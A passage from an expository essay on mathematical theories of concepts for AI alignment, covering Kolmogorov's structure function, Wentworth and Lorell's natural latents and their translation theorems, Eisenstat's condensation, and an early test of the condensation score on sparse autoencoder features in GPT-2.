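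Some patterns that people find useful would not appear as drops. Dennett describes a computer built from about 10^13 cells in the Game of Life and programmed to play chess. It is far easier to predict by thinking about chess moves than by updating cells, and gliders offer a similar saving on a smaller scale. But because the rule of the game is short and exact, the curve for a record of a random starting board and its later states would drop as soon as α was large enough to describe the rule, and describing gliders would cause no further drop. Gliders save computing time, which the structure function does not measure. Bédard and Bergeron suggest that their definition could be applied with limited computing resources, though some of their theorems might then fail.

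The drops also do not separate independent patterns in the same object. Suppose one pattern takes 200 bits to describe and saves 5,000, while a second, independent pattern takes 200 bits and saves 3,000. The curve drops at 200 bits, when the model includes the first pattern, and again at 400, when it includes both. No drop corresponds to the second pattern alone. If rotation, gravity and tides contributed to sea level in this way, a model at the last drop would contain all three, and someone who cared only about the tides would still have to find them inside it.

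## Natural latents as information that observations share

The structure function treats a data set as one long string, regardless of how the string divides into separate observations. This becomes a problem when many observations contain the same random-looking information. Suppose a data set x consists of ten records, each starting with the same 1,000-bit template, generated by coin tosses, and continuing with 500 fresh random bits. Although x is 15,000 bits long, a program that prints it needs to contain the template only once. K(x) is therefore about 1,000 + 10 × 500 = 6,000 bits, plus some tens of bits for the program's instructions.

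| Model of x | Bits to describe the model | Bits for the position of x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 15,000 bits | some tens | 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| Ten records that repeat some template | some tens | 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Ten records that repeat this template | about 1,000 | 5,000 | about 6,000 |
| Ten records that repeat some template, with the fresh bits of the first two fixed | about 1,000 | 5,000 | about 6,000 |

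The minimal sufficient statistic for x is the set of all sequences of ten records that repeat some template. It therefore counts the existence of a template as structure and the template's content as noise. A model that fixes the template is also sufficient, but so is a model of the same complexity and size that fixes the fresh bits of two records. More records would not help single out the template, because every good code contains it exactly once. A limit on running time would not help either, since all these models are fast.

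No short rule generates a species' genome, yet every member of the species carries most of it. Wentworth and Lorell put the consensus genome of dogs at about 1.2 gigabytes. Under Kolmogorov's split between structure and noise, most of that genome would count as noise, even in data on a thousand dogs.

### Mediation and redundancy

What distinguishes the template from the fresh bits is that all the records share it. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents uses this kind of sharing to define concepts. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observations, and write H(Λ|X) for the average number of bits needed to specify a variable Λ to someone who knows X. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

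- **Mediation:** given Λ, the observations are independent, so none of them gives any further information about the others.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Both conditions can hold approximately. For two observations, the mediation error is the number of bits that knowing one still saves in describing the other once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the largest H(Λ|Xᵢ).

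Suppose a source draws the template and all the fresh bits at random. The template then meets both conditions exactly. Given the template, only the fresh bits remain, and they are independent. Each record also contains the whole template. Other candidates fail:

- A constant, which contains no information about the template, leaves 1,000 bits that any two records share.
- The template without its last 100 bits leaves 100 shared bits.
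- The template plus the fresh bits of the first record fails redundancy, because the other nine records lack those 500 bits.

Temperature is a more familiar example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sufficiently large chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent given the temperature.

### Translation between two agents

The central theorem in Wentworth and Lorell concerns two latents that need not come from the same model. If Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. For two observations the error is at most

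H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′.

This holds because someone who knows both Λ and X₁ is missing at most ε_red bits of Λ′. Someone who knows only Λ is also missing whatever X₁ would add about Λ′. Since X₂ also determines Λ′ to within ε_red bits, all but at most ε_red bits of that addition are also information about X₂, and mediation limits this shared information to ε_med bits.

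Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority, heads or tails, is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

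A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. So any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. In the example of the ten records, any variable that explains why the records resemble one another contains the template, and anything that can be read from each record alone is a function of the template.

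This leads to a guarantee about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment, and the following assumptions hold:

1. They agree on how to divide some of what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂.
2. They assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
3. Each agent's latent mediates between the two parts.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when her latent is natural. The theorem above shows that a natural latent is enough. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

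The guarantee is useful to a designer whose concept is a natural latent, because an agent's latents that explain the same observations must contain that concept, however much else they include. But it only ensures that a translation exists. Suppose Bob stores f(T) instead of the template T, where f is a one-way function that maps 1,000-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Each record determines f(T), and f(T) determines T, so Bob's latent is natural too. Yet recovering T from it would be infeasible for anyone with limited computing time. Real agents have little reason to encrypt their concepts, but the theorem allows translations that are very hard to compute.

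### A customer and a bartender

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends the theory to Kolmogorov complexity. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that predicts by weighing every program that fits its data, favouring short ones. In the paper's example, one such reasoner walks into a foreign bar, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, another Solomonoff inductor, points to a drawing on the menu to check, then serves the drink the customer expected. They have agreed on a category after exchanging only a couple of examples. Theories of description length do little to explain this, since they usually treat the shortest program as a black box.

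The essay assumes that both reasoners already divide the scene into individual drinks, described by strings x₁, …, xₙ, and calls this its most egregious simplification. Each reasoner looks for a string Λ to which it can add a separate noise string for each drink. Λ and all the noise strings together must be close to the shortest description of the whole collection. Λ and one noise string must also be close to the shortest description of that one drink. In terms of complexity, the conditions are

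- mediation: K(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ);
- redundancy: K(xᵢ) ≈ K(Λ) + K(xᵢ|Λ) for every i.

For the ten records, the template satisfies both conditions, since 6,000 = 1,000 + 10 × 500 and 1,500 = 1,000 + 500. A constant fails the mediation condition because the right side would be 15,000 instead of 6,000. The template plus the fresh bits of the first record satisfies mediation but fails the other condition, because describing the second record with it would take 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 bits when 1,500 are enough.

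The proof uses graphs in which each node is a string. A graph holds if the joint complexity of the strings is about the sum of each string's complexity given its parents, a requirement known as the algorithmic Markov condition. For two drinks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mediation by Λ gives the graph x₁ ← Λ → x₂.
2. If Λ′ is redundant, x₁ and x₂ each determine it, so one can attach a copy of Λ′ at each end: Λ′ ← x₁ ← Λ → x₂ → Λ′.
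3. Removing x₁ and x₂ from the chain leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, at the cost of a logarithmic error.
4. This graph gives the joint complexity as K(Λ) + 2K(Λ′|Λ). The two copies are the same string, so the true value is K(Λ) + K(Λ′|Λ). Hence K(Λ′|Λ) ≈ 0.

If the customer and the bartender both find natural latents for the same drinks, a short program can convert either latent into the other. When the bartender makes a new drink from the same latent and fresh noise, the customer's latent compresses it almost perfectly, so the customer gets what they expected. The program may still be slow to run, so the problem of the one-way function remains.

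A real bar serves several kinds of drink. The essay proposes that both reasoners look for a partition in which the drinks within each category have a natural latent and drinks from different categories share no information. If such a partition exists, it is unique, because its categories are the connected groups formed by linking every two drinks that share information. The essay does not work out how well this uniqueness holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

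Taken literally, the independence is implausible, because a beer and a cocktail share glasses, liquids and prices. The essay therefore proposes that each reasoner measure complexity given the background knowledge it expects the other to have. Given that knowledge, the only information beers still share is specific to beer. The essay also conjectures that background knowledge is mostly organised into natural latents, which would help the reasoners agree on what to take as given.

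### Kosoy's review

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the essay favourably. Because natural latents carry over to algorithmic information theory, she became more inclined to think they matter for the theory of agents, and less inclined to see them as a by-product of treating Bayesian networks as the right description of the world. She also found the algorithmic version of those networks interesting in itself. Her main criticism was that the essay contains no rigorous example or proof that algorithmic natural latents exist.

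She suggested a construction she thought would fill the gap. Let Λ be a high-complexity program that computes a total function, run it on long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ, and let xᵢ be its output on φᵢ. With high probability, Λ should be a natural latent for the outputs.

In the simple case of the repeated template, Λ is the program that puts the template in front of its input. In general, though, the construction works only when every output determines the complex part of the program. For example, suppose a program contains a secret 1,000-bit string and returns its input unchanged unless the input begins with the secret. The function is total and its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but its outputs on random inputs almost certainly reveal nothing about the secret, so neither mediation nor redundancy holds.

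Kosoy also noticed a resemblance to sophistication, which likewise describes data by a total program and an input, and thought the connection worth investigating. In the example of the ten records, sophistication does not select the model that fixes the template, because a simpler model gives an equally short code. The conditions for a natural latent select the template because they also use the division of the data into records. In this example, they choose among the sufficient models without using a tolerance.

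Kosoy thought the appeal to background knowledge needed more justification. She also argued that real categories depend partly on values. An agent cares more about some features than others, depending on its preferences and the laws of its universe, and this affects which categories are useful. A formalism that uses only the data cannot reflect this, although she thought rate-distortion theory, which measures how much detail a description may lose, might help.

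### Factoring several world models

Both versions of the theory start from observations that are already divided up. This assumes part of the answer to ontology identification, where we also want to know why people have a concept of a strawberry but not of half a strawberry joined to half a table. A later proposal tries to obtain the concepts from a collection of world models instead.

The proposal treats each world model as a black box, a function from sensory data to predictions or actions. A single black box gives no reason to break it into parts, and the shortest program for it may have no recognisable parts. With several boxes, one can ask how best to compress them together. The proposal generalises the algorithmic Markov condition by using a graph in which each arrow is a piece of computation, called an abstraction. Information flows along the arrows to a final node for each world model,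 which produces that model's output. The graph is acceptable if it reproduces every model's behaviour and the complexities of the abstractions add up to the joint complexity of the models.

Suppose two agents process their observations with the same function h, which computes what is true about strawberries. One then applies g₁ and the other g₂ to reach different predictions. If h takes 10,000 bits, g₁ takes 2,000 and g₂ takes 3,000, and the three have nothing in common, describing the agents separately takes 25,000 bits and describing them together takes 15,000. The 10,000-bit saving reflects the shared abstraction. In principle, one can detect it from the agents' behaviour alone, without agreeing on how to divide the observations.

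The problem then becomes which agents to choose. If both agents know about strawberries and tables, h can contain both subjects, and the condition does not separate them. A third agent that knows only about strawberries would help isolate that part. The shortest joint program may also work differently from the networks inside the agents, so finding h might not show a designer where the concept is in an agent's model. Joint complexity is also uncomputable, like K. The proposal is best seen as a definition of shared computation, without a method yet for finding it.

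### Choosing the parts

In the original theory, the way x is divided can determine whether the template of the ten records is a natural latent. Dividing x into its first five records and its last five again makes the template the natural latent. But if one part contains all the bits in odd positions and the other all the bits in even positions, each part contains a different half of the template. The parts are then independent, so the constant is a natural latent and the template no longer is.

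Many reasonable ways of dividing a system give the same latent. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. When this tendency is strong, distant regions are independent given the overall direction of the magnets, and one can infer that direction from any large region. The choice of regions hardly matters, as long as they are large and far apart. Adjacent magnets would not work because they affect each other directly.

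Having different latents for different parts can even be desirable, because each can be a genuine physical concept. Within a container of gas that exchanges heat and matter with its surroundings, temperature, pressure and density together form a natural latent over separated chunks. If the gas pushes through pistons of equal area against a second gas with a different temperature and density, the two gases have the same pressure near equilibrium, so pressure alone is a natural latent across them. If they exchange heat instead, temperature is the natural latent.

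*You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* describes a way to search for suitable parts by starting with many small variables and looking for groups of them, possibly overlapping, over which some informative natural latent exists. One set of variables may yield several such collections of groups at different levels of organisation. The groups don't have to be fixed in advance, but both agents must still start with the same small variables, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of variables.

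### When no natural latent exists

Two observations X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observations are independent given that common value. Most pairs of correlated variables do not meet this condition.

Three tosses of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent, even approximately. The tosses are independent given the bias, but a single toss gives little information about it. Any variable that the first toss determines is either a constant or equivalent to the first toss. A constant leaves the tosses correlated. The first toss cannot be recovered from the other two, and knowing it doesn't make those two independent.

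Grouping the observations helps, because each of two sets of 500 tosses gives a fair estimate of the bias. Observations of dogs need grouping too, since one dog may have three legs, but a thousand dogs chosen at random will show that four is normal. Assembling such sets looks circular, because it requires already knowing which animals are dogs. The partition in the bar is one way to avoid this circularity, because it finds the categories and their latents together.

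Even with large groups, the approximation can be poor. Two batches of 1,000 tosses of the coin with unknown bias share about 3.9 bits of information. Whether heads were in the majority accounts for about 0.9 of them, leaving a mediation error of about 3 bits. Rounding the bias more finely captures more of the shared information but raises the redundancy error, because the two batches more often fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. The template has no such trade-off because every record contains an exact copy. The theory therefore suits facts that are copied exactly, or quantities averaged over enormous numbers of particles, better than it suits quantities estimated from modest samples.

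In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth offered a reason to expect natural latents in physics. Given a random function from a million bits to one bit, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits can do almost no better than guess the output. Chaotic systems behave similarly, since later states depend on ever finer details of the initial state. Even a superintelligence with limited measurements could predict only the few quantities that do not depend on those details, such as the energy of an isolated gas.

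Being conserved isn't enough, however. A commenter gave the example of a row of random bits in which an even number flip at each step, so the parity of the row (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) never changes. If the parts are the individual bits, parity fails both conditions, because no part of the row reveals it and, once it is known, all the bits but one determine the last. Parity satisfies both conditions if the parts are instead whole rows at widely separated times. This is another case where the choice of parts decides whether a quantity counts as a concept.

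### How much approximation the theory tolerates

Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker definition in the March 2025 version of their paper. It allowed a latent to contain noise of its own, so adding an unrelated coin toss to a natural latent produced another natural latent. Such latents are called stochastic, and latents that every observation determines are called deterministic. Translating between two agents' stochastic latents required the further assumption that the latents are related only through the observations. Wentworth and Lorell later called this assumption an "ugly and confusing caveat" and switched to deterministic latents in the September version.

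Stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, because one can search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. It would be useful if a good stochastic latent always implied a good deterministic one. In a commenter's example, the temperature of a bathroom determines both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goosebumps. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but if both appear at the same threshold, each reveals whether the temperature is above it, which is a deterministic latent.

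In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof for the general case. The proof relied on a claim from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that replacing a redundant latent with a fresh sample drawn using only one of the observations increases the redundancy error by at most a factor of nine. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts how Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding a fatal flaw. In their counterexample, the error grew by a factor of more than ten, and further work produced examples in which the factor grows without limit. At one point Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. The translation theorem for deterministic latents did not depend on the faulty step.

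*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* then showed that a deterministic latent with limited error always exists for two observations X and Y. A copy of either observation mediates perfectly, with a redundancy error of H(Y|X) for a copy of Y and H(X|Y) for a copy of X. A constant is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error equal to the information that X and Y share. Choosing the best of these three latents limits the error to the smallest of these quantities. In numerical tests, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

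David Lorell proved the general statement in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models and the proof checker Lean. According to *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many observations there are. The constant cannot be below about 1.948.

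The size of the constant matters for small concepts. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 means the deterministic one can have an error of up to 0.96 bits. That is negligible for a template of 1,000 bits, but it is almost all the information in a yes-or-no concept, which holds at most one bit.

The theorem would be false if it did not allow the mediation error to increase. For example, let X be a fair coin toss and let Y agree with it 90% of the time. A latent that reveals X with a probability of 1% and is otherwise blank has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, which is 100 times as much. Lowering the 1% can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

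The assumption that the agents make identical predictions is also fragile, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses. Suppose Bob is certain that the ten records share a template, while Alice gives this a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise expects 15,000 independent random bits. Encoding the records with Alice's probabilities instead of Bob's takes at most 50 extra bits out of about 6,000. But a constant is an almost perfect natural latent for Alice, while Bob's natural latent contains 1,000 bits.

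One response is that 50 bits of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts, just as one decisive experiment can. Another is to require that a latent remain natural when the weights of the competing hypotheses change. A latent that meets this requirement is approximately natural under each hypothesis separately. If the records are split into two groups of five, "the shared template, if there is one" meets it, because either group is enough to determine whether there is a template and what it is. Alice could adopt that latent before seeing any data, and it would match Bob's once she saw the evidence.

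A single natural latent captures only the information that all the chosen observations share. If no natural latent exists, a possible substitute is the most informative variable that each observation approximately determines. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for settling whether such a variable always exists. Representing information that only some observations share requires several latents at once. The theory of condensation allows for this, and *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case of that theory.

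## Condensation as a way to divide a description into concepts

Condensation, which Sam Eisenstat proposed in 2025, is a theory of how to divide a description of the world into several concepts at once, including concepts that apply to only some of the observations. A condensed description must be short, and it must also let people answer each question by fetching only the relevant pieces. In most theories of description length, only shortness matters, but the shortest program for some data can be unintelligible, and people may have to run all of it before they can answer any question about the data.

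In the review *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) compares such a description to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The sole aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the best arrangement puts differential equations in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. If each subject's notebook contained its own copy, the clerk would fetch the same material twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

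### Givens, pieces and scores

Formally, a random variable model is a finite list of random variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a joint probability distribution. Eisenstat calls these variables the givens. A latent variable model for them is a collection of latent variables, which correspond to the notebooks. Each latent Y_A has a label A, the set of givens it contributes to. These labels make up the contribution relation. There can be a latent for every non-empty set of givens, but most are usually constants, which hold no information. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to a given together determine it.

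To answer a question about a set J of givens, one fetches every latent whose label overlaps J. The simple score is the sum of their entropies, where the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable. But anyone who fetches a latent also fetches all those with wider labels, and can use them to decode it. The conditioned score takes this into account:

score(J) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_B whose label B strictly contains A),

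where the sum covers every A that overlaps J. The score can never be less than H(X_J), the entropy of the answer, because the latents determine the answer. A condensation is perfect if the conditioned score equals H(X_J) for every J.

For example, suppose three records describe a beagle, a poodle and a cat. Each is 1,500 bits long and starts with the same 1,000 random bits, which stand for what mammals have in common. The two dog records also share the next 300 bits. The remaining bits are independent. The best arrangement has five pieces.

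| Piece | Contributes to | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | all three records | 1,000 |
| Dog | beagle, poodle | 300 |
| Beagle only | beagle | 200 |
| Poodle only | poodle | 200 |
| Cat only | cat | 500 |

We can compare this with storing three complete records separately, and with compressing everything into one file.

| Question | Fewest bits possible | Five pieces | Separate records | One file |
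|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Cat | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Beagle and poodle | 1,700 | 1,700 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| Beagle and cat | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| All three | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 2,200 |

Only the division into these five pieces minimizes the number of bits needed for every question. Moving the dog bits into the mammal piece would add 300 unnecessary bits to any question about the cat alone. Kolmogorov's split would count all 2,200 bits as noise, since no short rule generates them. The records also have no single natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. The two dogs' records are still dependent given the mammal bits alone, and the dog bits can't be added to the latent because the cat's record lacks them.

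### The objectivity theorem

A condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. Each given must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it, and each latent must depend on the others only through those with wider labels, once these are known. (More precisely, the latents form a Bayesian network in which wider latents are the parents of narrower ones.)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same givens. For any set A of givens, all of Alice's latents whose labels contain A together determine all of Bob's latents whose labels contain A, and vice versa. For example, Alice's mammal and dog pieces together determine Bob's mammal and dog pieces, and vice versa.

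Alice's pieces don't have to match Bob's one by one. Suppose Bob makes his dog piece by taking the 300 dog bits and flipping each one whose corresponding bit in the mammal piece is a 1. His scores are still perfect, because anyone who fetches the dog piece also has the mammal piece and can undo the flips. But no one can learn anything about Bob's dog piece from Alice's dog piece alone, so a designer who wanted to translate the concept of a dog would have to translate the mammal piece too.

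Real models are at best approximate condensations, and the general objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper) covers them. Let W be any of Bob's latents, or several of them together. Choose two groups of givens, J₁ and J₂. Let F₁ be all of Alice's latents that contribute to something in J₁, let F₂ be the same for J₂, and let G be the latents in both F₁ and F₂. Then

H(W|G) ≤ H(W|X_J₁) + H(W|X_J₂) + I(F₁; F₂|G),

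where the last term is the number of bits that F₁ and F₂ still share once G is known. With more groups, one applies the inequality repeatedly. Each extra group adds one term of each kind, and G shrinks to the latents that contribute to every group.

The proof begins with F₁, which determines the givens in J₁ and so leaves at most H(W|X_J₁) bits of W unknown. F₂ likewise leaves at most H(W|X_J₂) bits unknown. Nearly all of W can therefore be recovered from either collection alone, so it must be in their common part G, apart from those unknown bits and any dependence between F₁ and F₂ that G does not explain.

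The two models must agree on the givens and their probabilities, and in each model the latents must determine the givens. The inequality holds even if neither model is a good condensation, but the bound is useful only if the terms on the right are small. The first two terms depend only on how well the givens reveal Bob's latents, and the third depends only on how well Alice's wider latents explain the dependence among her narrower ones. In the example, if J₁ is the beagle and J₂ is the poodle, then G consists of Alice's mammal and dog pieces, all three errors are zero, and G determines Bob's mammal and dog pieces exactly.

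Suppose both models score within ε bits of the minimum on every question. Then the inequality implies that, for a set A of k givens, Alice's latents whose labels contain A determine Bob's to within (2k − 1)ε bits. With ε = 0.1, the error for the two dogs is at most 0.3 bits, which is negligible compared with 1,300 bits. For a concept that applies to 1,000 givens, the bound is about 200 bits, so larger groups are needed to get a useful result.

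The theorem resembles the classical result that any sufficient statistic determines the minimal one. If Alice's latents satisfy the independence condition exactly and each given determines the latents that contribute to it in Bob's model, her latents determine his, even if hers contain much more. Both results require probabilities to be supplied, whereas Kolmogorov's theory does not. The classical theory gives one summary of everything relevant, while condensation gives several concepts and specifies which givens each one is about. The drawback is that a perfect condensation often doesn't exist.

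Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, and was looking for agreement between agents without a universally correct way to represent things. Demski points out that the mathematics does not reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which the right latents are unique up to translation.

### When perfect condensation is impossible

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin tosses, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. These three givens have no perfect condensation. Any two of them are independent, so no two share information that could be recovered from either one alone. A perfect condensation would therefore have only private latents, which would make the three givens jointly independent. They are not, because any two determine the third.

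We could store any two of X₁, X₂ and X₃ and use both to compute the third, which requires one extra bit when someone asks about the third alone. The data give no reason to prefer any of these imperfect arrangements, and agents that chose different ones would have different concepts. Demski attributes such failures to condense perfectly to negative interaction information, which occurs when learning one variable makes two others more dependent. In these cases even an approximately perfect condensation can be impossible.

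The theory can do better when the only difficulty is that each given provides too little information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads, and each of 1,000 tosses is a given. One toss does not determine which kind of coin it is. Making the kind of coin a shared latent raises the information needed to answer a question about one toss from 1 bit to about 1.47 bits, but lowers it for a question about all the tosses from 1,000 bits to about 470.

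Any 21 tosses, though, leave less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin, so we can apply the objectivity theorem to two separate groups of 21 tosses. The kind of coin is Alice's only latent that contributes to both groups. If any 21 tosses reveal Bob's shared latent equally well, the kind of coin determines his latent to within 0.0002 bits, despite the poor scores on single tosses.

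Eisenstat has generalised this approach under the name of almost perfect condensation. It has three conditions:

- There are at most n latents.
- Any more than k of the givens that a latent contributes to determine it to within ε bits.
- Given their common part, any two collections of latents share at most ε bits, provided that each collection includes every latent wider than its members.

If Alice and Bob model the same givens and both models meet these conditions, each of Bob's latents is determined to within about 2nε bits by those of Alice's latents that cover all but at most k of its givens. The error depends on the number of latents, not directly on the number of givens. If the labels also differ by enough givens, the two models' latents should pair off one to one, with the wider latents still serving as context.

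Eisenstat gives the example of a bag of loaded dice. Each given is the sum of the rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many of the sums. For suitable numbers of dice and rolls, the bias of each die is a shared latent. This example is more interesting than copied bits because no observation shows the roll of a single die. Eisenstat would still like less artificial examples and a definition with fewer arbitrary choices.

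Pictures are a harder case. If each given is the colour of one point, a hundred scattered points reveal more about the shape of a tree than a hundred adjacent ones, so counting points is a poor test of whether a sample is large enough. One can instead require the sample to come within a certain distance of every part of the tree, but someone must choose that distance. The latents for the tree and a branch are also hard to separate if the branch makes up a large part of the tree, because points that miss the branch may not reveal the tree's overall shape.

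A random walk shows a weaker kind of agreement. Suppose a position moves up or down by one at each of 1,000 steps. Alice's widest latent is the position at step 500, and her narrower ones are positions halfway through the remaining intervals. Bob starts with step 400 and divides the intervals differently. Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, because the past and future are independent given the position at any step. Estimating Bob's position at step 400 from the starting point and Alice's position at step 500 typically gives an error of about nine. Adding her narrower latents for steps 375 and 437 reduces the error to about four. So each of Bob's latents corresponds roughly to a few of Alice's, and neither set of steps is the right one. Eisenstat asks whether this rough correspondence is the best possible result for such systems, and whether it extends to models of magnets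 near the temperature at which their large-scale order disappears.

### Strings instead of random variables

Condensation also has an algorithmic version, in which the givens and latents are particular strings and program length replaces entropy. One difficulty, which is not visible in Shannon's entropy, is that recording a single toss of a heavily biased coin takes a whole bit, even though the toss contains much less than one bit of information on average.

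*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates this with a random 1,000-bit string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, one latent string would record the 70%, and a separate string for each bit would record the rest. But 1,000 separate strings take at least 1,000 bits, while the whole string can be compressed to about 881. A condensation must either leave out the 70% or combine the bits into groups, and with groups, answering a question about one bit requires reading the string for its whole group.

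The same essay credits Eisenstat with a possible fix, perhaps unfinished, in which the widest latent defines a probability distribution over the others. Each latent adds to the score according to its probability under that distribution. A one adds about 0.51 bits and a zero about 1.74, for an average of 0.88 bits when 70% are ones. This brings probabilities back into the algorithmic theory as part of a latent rather than as an assumption about the source.

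### Who supplies the questions

The theory does not derive the givens. Demski explains that Eisenstat avoided calling them observations because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. Demski prefers to treat them as questions of interest, whose answers need not be directly observable. This makes the theory easier to interpret, but the choice of questions still affects which concepts result. If we remove the cat from the three records, the mammal and dog pieces merge into one piece of 1,300 bits. Similarly, a designer who supplied measurements of many diamonds but no graphite might get a single concept that combines diamond and carbon.

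Two agents may only need to agree on some concrete givens, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The theorem could then extend their agreement to more abstract concepts. This helps substantially if the readings are easier to agree on than the concepts, but the designer must still choose readings that distinguish the concepts of interest.

Another weakness is the model of retrieval. Demski finds it artificial to assume that several questions arrive together and that the clerk fetches everything tagged with any of them. The results depend on this assumption, which is hard to justify except by those results. In the example of the three records, separate copies are as good as the five pieces until someone asks about two animals at once. Keeping one notebook per question is perfect only if the questions never share information or never arrive together, though a commenter on the review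 objected that it is always perfect.

If the clerk could use a program to decide what to fetch, the best solution would be the trivial one of storing a separately compressed answer to every possible question. Demski suggests avoiding this by penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Penalizing storage alone would favor compressing everything together. A useful theory of concepts might lie between these two extremes, but nobody has yet shown that it would have an objectivity theorem.

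Condensation also ignores computing time, so, as with natural latents, a translation between two agents' concepts may exist and still be infeasible to compute.

Another commenter asked how the theory could answer standard worries about interpreting AI systems, such as that different types of AI may not organise information in the same way. Someone replied that the theory provides some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem similarly, since it proves that they do under some conditions, and that it offers a framework for proving more. The commenter asked how strong this evidence was, and was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, because their assumptions can narrow the theorems in ways that are easy to misread, and the theories may leave out something as important as the amount of computation required.

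### Trying the score on neural networks

Demski proposes two uses in machine learning. The first is to treat a network's internal activations as the givens and condense them into features. The second is to design new networks whose structure resembles a condensation. Neither the definition nor the theorem provides an algorithm for finding a good condensation.

An early trial on small language models instead used the score to compare features found by existing methods. The givens were the words at each position in a short text, and each feature was labeled with the set of positions it correlated with. On the opening words of children's stories, sparse autoencoders scored better than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. One autoencoder feature responded to the phrase "once upon a time there was a", so it carried information about every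 position.

The order reversed on a task in which the network, GPT-2 small, had to recognise a repeated word chosen from a pool of 50. The choice of word contains about 5.6 bits of information. The autoencoder split it into yes-or-no features, such as whether the word was "gym". Four such features, each active for one word in 50, together hold only about 0.6 bits. The principal components divided the pool more coarsely. Each was active for about a fifth of the words, and four of them can hold up to 2.9 bits.

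These results suggest that the score can detect when a method splits one concept into many, but they do not test the objectivity theorem. A direct test would compare dictionaries trained from different random seeds, whose features often differ, and check whether the best-scoring ones contain the same information about the same givens.

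## From structure to the things values refer to

The fifth premise is that designers can pick individual concepts out of the structural part of a model and attach values to them. In 2025, two contributors to the web forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the structure function could help with this.

### Finding the dog in a program

Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, argued that people can care only about things they could easily understand or influence, and that this should make those things easier to find in an AI's model. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel commented that Q Home was looking for the Kolmogorov structure function. Q Home replied that the proposal needed both a measure of complexity for different classes of models and a natural way to connect models, so that one could identify the same diamond in two of them. The structure function might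 provide the measure, but Q Home did not see how it could connect the models.

Gietelink Oldenziel thought the theory could represent two models of the same data. Any object is ultimately a binary string, and two codes can describe different sets that both contain that string. Each set might hold the typical outputs of a probabilistic model, such as a language model.

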